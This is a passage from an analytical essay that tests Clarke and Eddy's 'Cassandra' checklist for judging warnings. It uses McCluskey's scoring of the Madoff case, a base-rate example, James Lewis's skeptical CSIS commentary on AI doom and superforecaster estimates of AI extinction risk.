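Yudkowsky was also not obviously being ignored. MIRI (2017) announced a three-year grant of $3.75 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and 341 donors gave another $2.5 million in that year's fundraiser. According to MIRI's January newsletter, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna came back from a leading machine-learning conference in December 2017 with the impression that "long-term safety is slowly going mainstream". Governments had done little, so Yudkowsky fits the Cassandra role better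 as someone officials ignored than as someone his field ignored.

### Cases that came true

McCluskey's larger doubt was whether the checklist can identify true warnings. Clarke and Eddy developed it, according to Big Think, by "sifting through history to find past Cassandras", so all seven founding cases are warnings that came true. Such cases can show what ignored true warnings have in common, but not how they differ from false ones. For example, an abrasive manner is a useful sign only if people who are wrong tend to be less abrasive, and finding that out requires studying people who were wrong.

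McCluskey makes his living largely by judging which companies are good investments. He wrote that thousands of people as competent as the book's Citigroup Cassandra are trying to get attention or move prices by warning that something is wrong with a particular company. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. He did not believe that Clarke and Eddy had found anything special about the Citigroup warning.

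His scoring of the Madoff case comes closest to a test of the checklist. Of the 24 factors, he counted ten that supported the warning, eight that clearly did not and six that were unclear. He read this as giving somewhat low priority to a warning that was correct. He also struggled to judge some factors, asking where he was supposed to get decent evidence about the anxiety levels of a Cassandra he had never met.

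McCluskey gave the Madoff warning a low rating on the first group of factors, which concerns the warning itself. One factor in that group is whether people dismiss a danger because it has never happened before, and he marked it as clearly absent, presumably because investment fraud is common. The warning therefore scored lower because it described a familiar crime. Superintelligence would score much higher on the same group, since it is unprecedented, sounds outlandish and would do enormous harm. A user of the checklist could easily rank the AI warning above the Madoff warning for reasons unrelated to whether either is true.

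This was one man's scoring of one case, so it cannot show how often the checklist fails. McCluskey also started applying it to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, underdiagnosed thyroid disease and "dihydrogen monoxide" (a joke name for water), and each time reached what he called a firm "maybe".

### Why most warnings that pass could still be false

When true warnings are rare, even a good checklist can pass mostly false ones. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true, and their checklist passes 80% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones. It would pass 8 true warnings and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of the warnings that passed would be true. Officials would also discard 2 true warnings. If 100 of the 1,000 warnings were true, the same checklist would pass 80 true ones and 180 false ones, and the share would rise to 31%.

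Nobody knows the real figures, and they cannot be estimated from seven successes. Clarke nevertheless wrote in The Penn Gazette that the experts behind the book's future cases are "very likely to be right". That claim goes well beyond the book, where he and Eddy declined to endorse the predictions, and the checklist does not support it.

The obvious reply is that Clarke and Eddy never meant the checklist to settle which warnings are true. Wikipedia's *Warnings (book)* describes it as a way to help determine which ones decision-makers "should look into more closely". In the invented example, it cuts 1,000 warnings to 206 and keeps most of the true ones, which would help a small office. If each inquiry cost $1 million, preventing one $10 billion disaster would pay for all 206 almost fifty times over. McCluskey accepted a version of this argument. He thought a warning office was "cheap enough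 to be worth trying", though the book gave him little hope that it would make much difference.

I find this reply convincing for inquiries but not for anything expensive.

Yudkowsky now wants no one anywhere to build superintelligence, and a government would need much better evidence than a place on a shortlist to act on that. The size of the possible loss alone cannot decide the matter, because anyone can attach an enormous loss to a silly prediction.

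Another reply is that Clarke and Eddy do discuss failed warnings. They cover the Y2K computer bug and the "population bomb", the prediction that famines would increase from the 1970s. McCluskey found it unclear how their advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, argued from population figures and felt strongly about the subject, so he might well have scored high as a Cassandra. Y2K is harder to classify, since programmers spent years fixing the bug before the date arrived, and a warning that people act on in time can look false afterwards.

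### A security analyst's opposing view

James A. Lewis, who directed the technology program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew the opposite lesson from past warnings. His CSIS commentary, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, does not mention *Warnings*, but he wrote it for much the same readers. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 The New Republic announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers called a world population of four billion unsustainable, and it has since reached eight billion. Lewis thinks that fear of nuclear war taught people to expect catastrophe from technology, and that the internet rewards frightening stories. He worries that rules based on such fears will hold back economies and hurt poorer people most.

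Clarke and Eddy picked warnings that came true and Lewis picked warnings that did not, so neither list shows how often warnings in general are right. Lewis also says little about AI itself. He states that the people predicting an existential threat are wrong, then turns to why they say it. Past failed predictions are especially weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. And he accepts that nuclear weapons once posed an existential risk, so he cannot claim that technology never does.

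McCluskey complained that *Warnings* praises data-driven Cassandras but is itself mostly "anecdote-driven". He referred readers to Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, who study failed forecasts as well as successful ones. Tetlock's work brought fame to "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. In a 2022 study that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' records are a reason to prefer the lower number, but not a strong one. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, reported in 2025 that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI's progress on three standard benchmarks.
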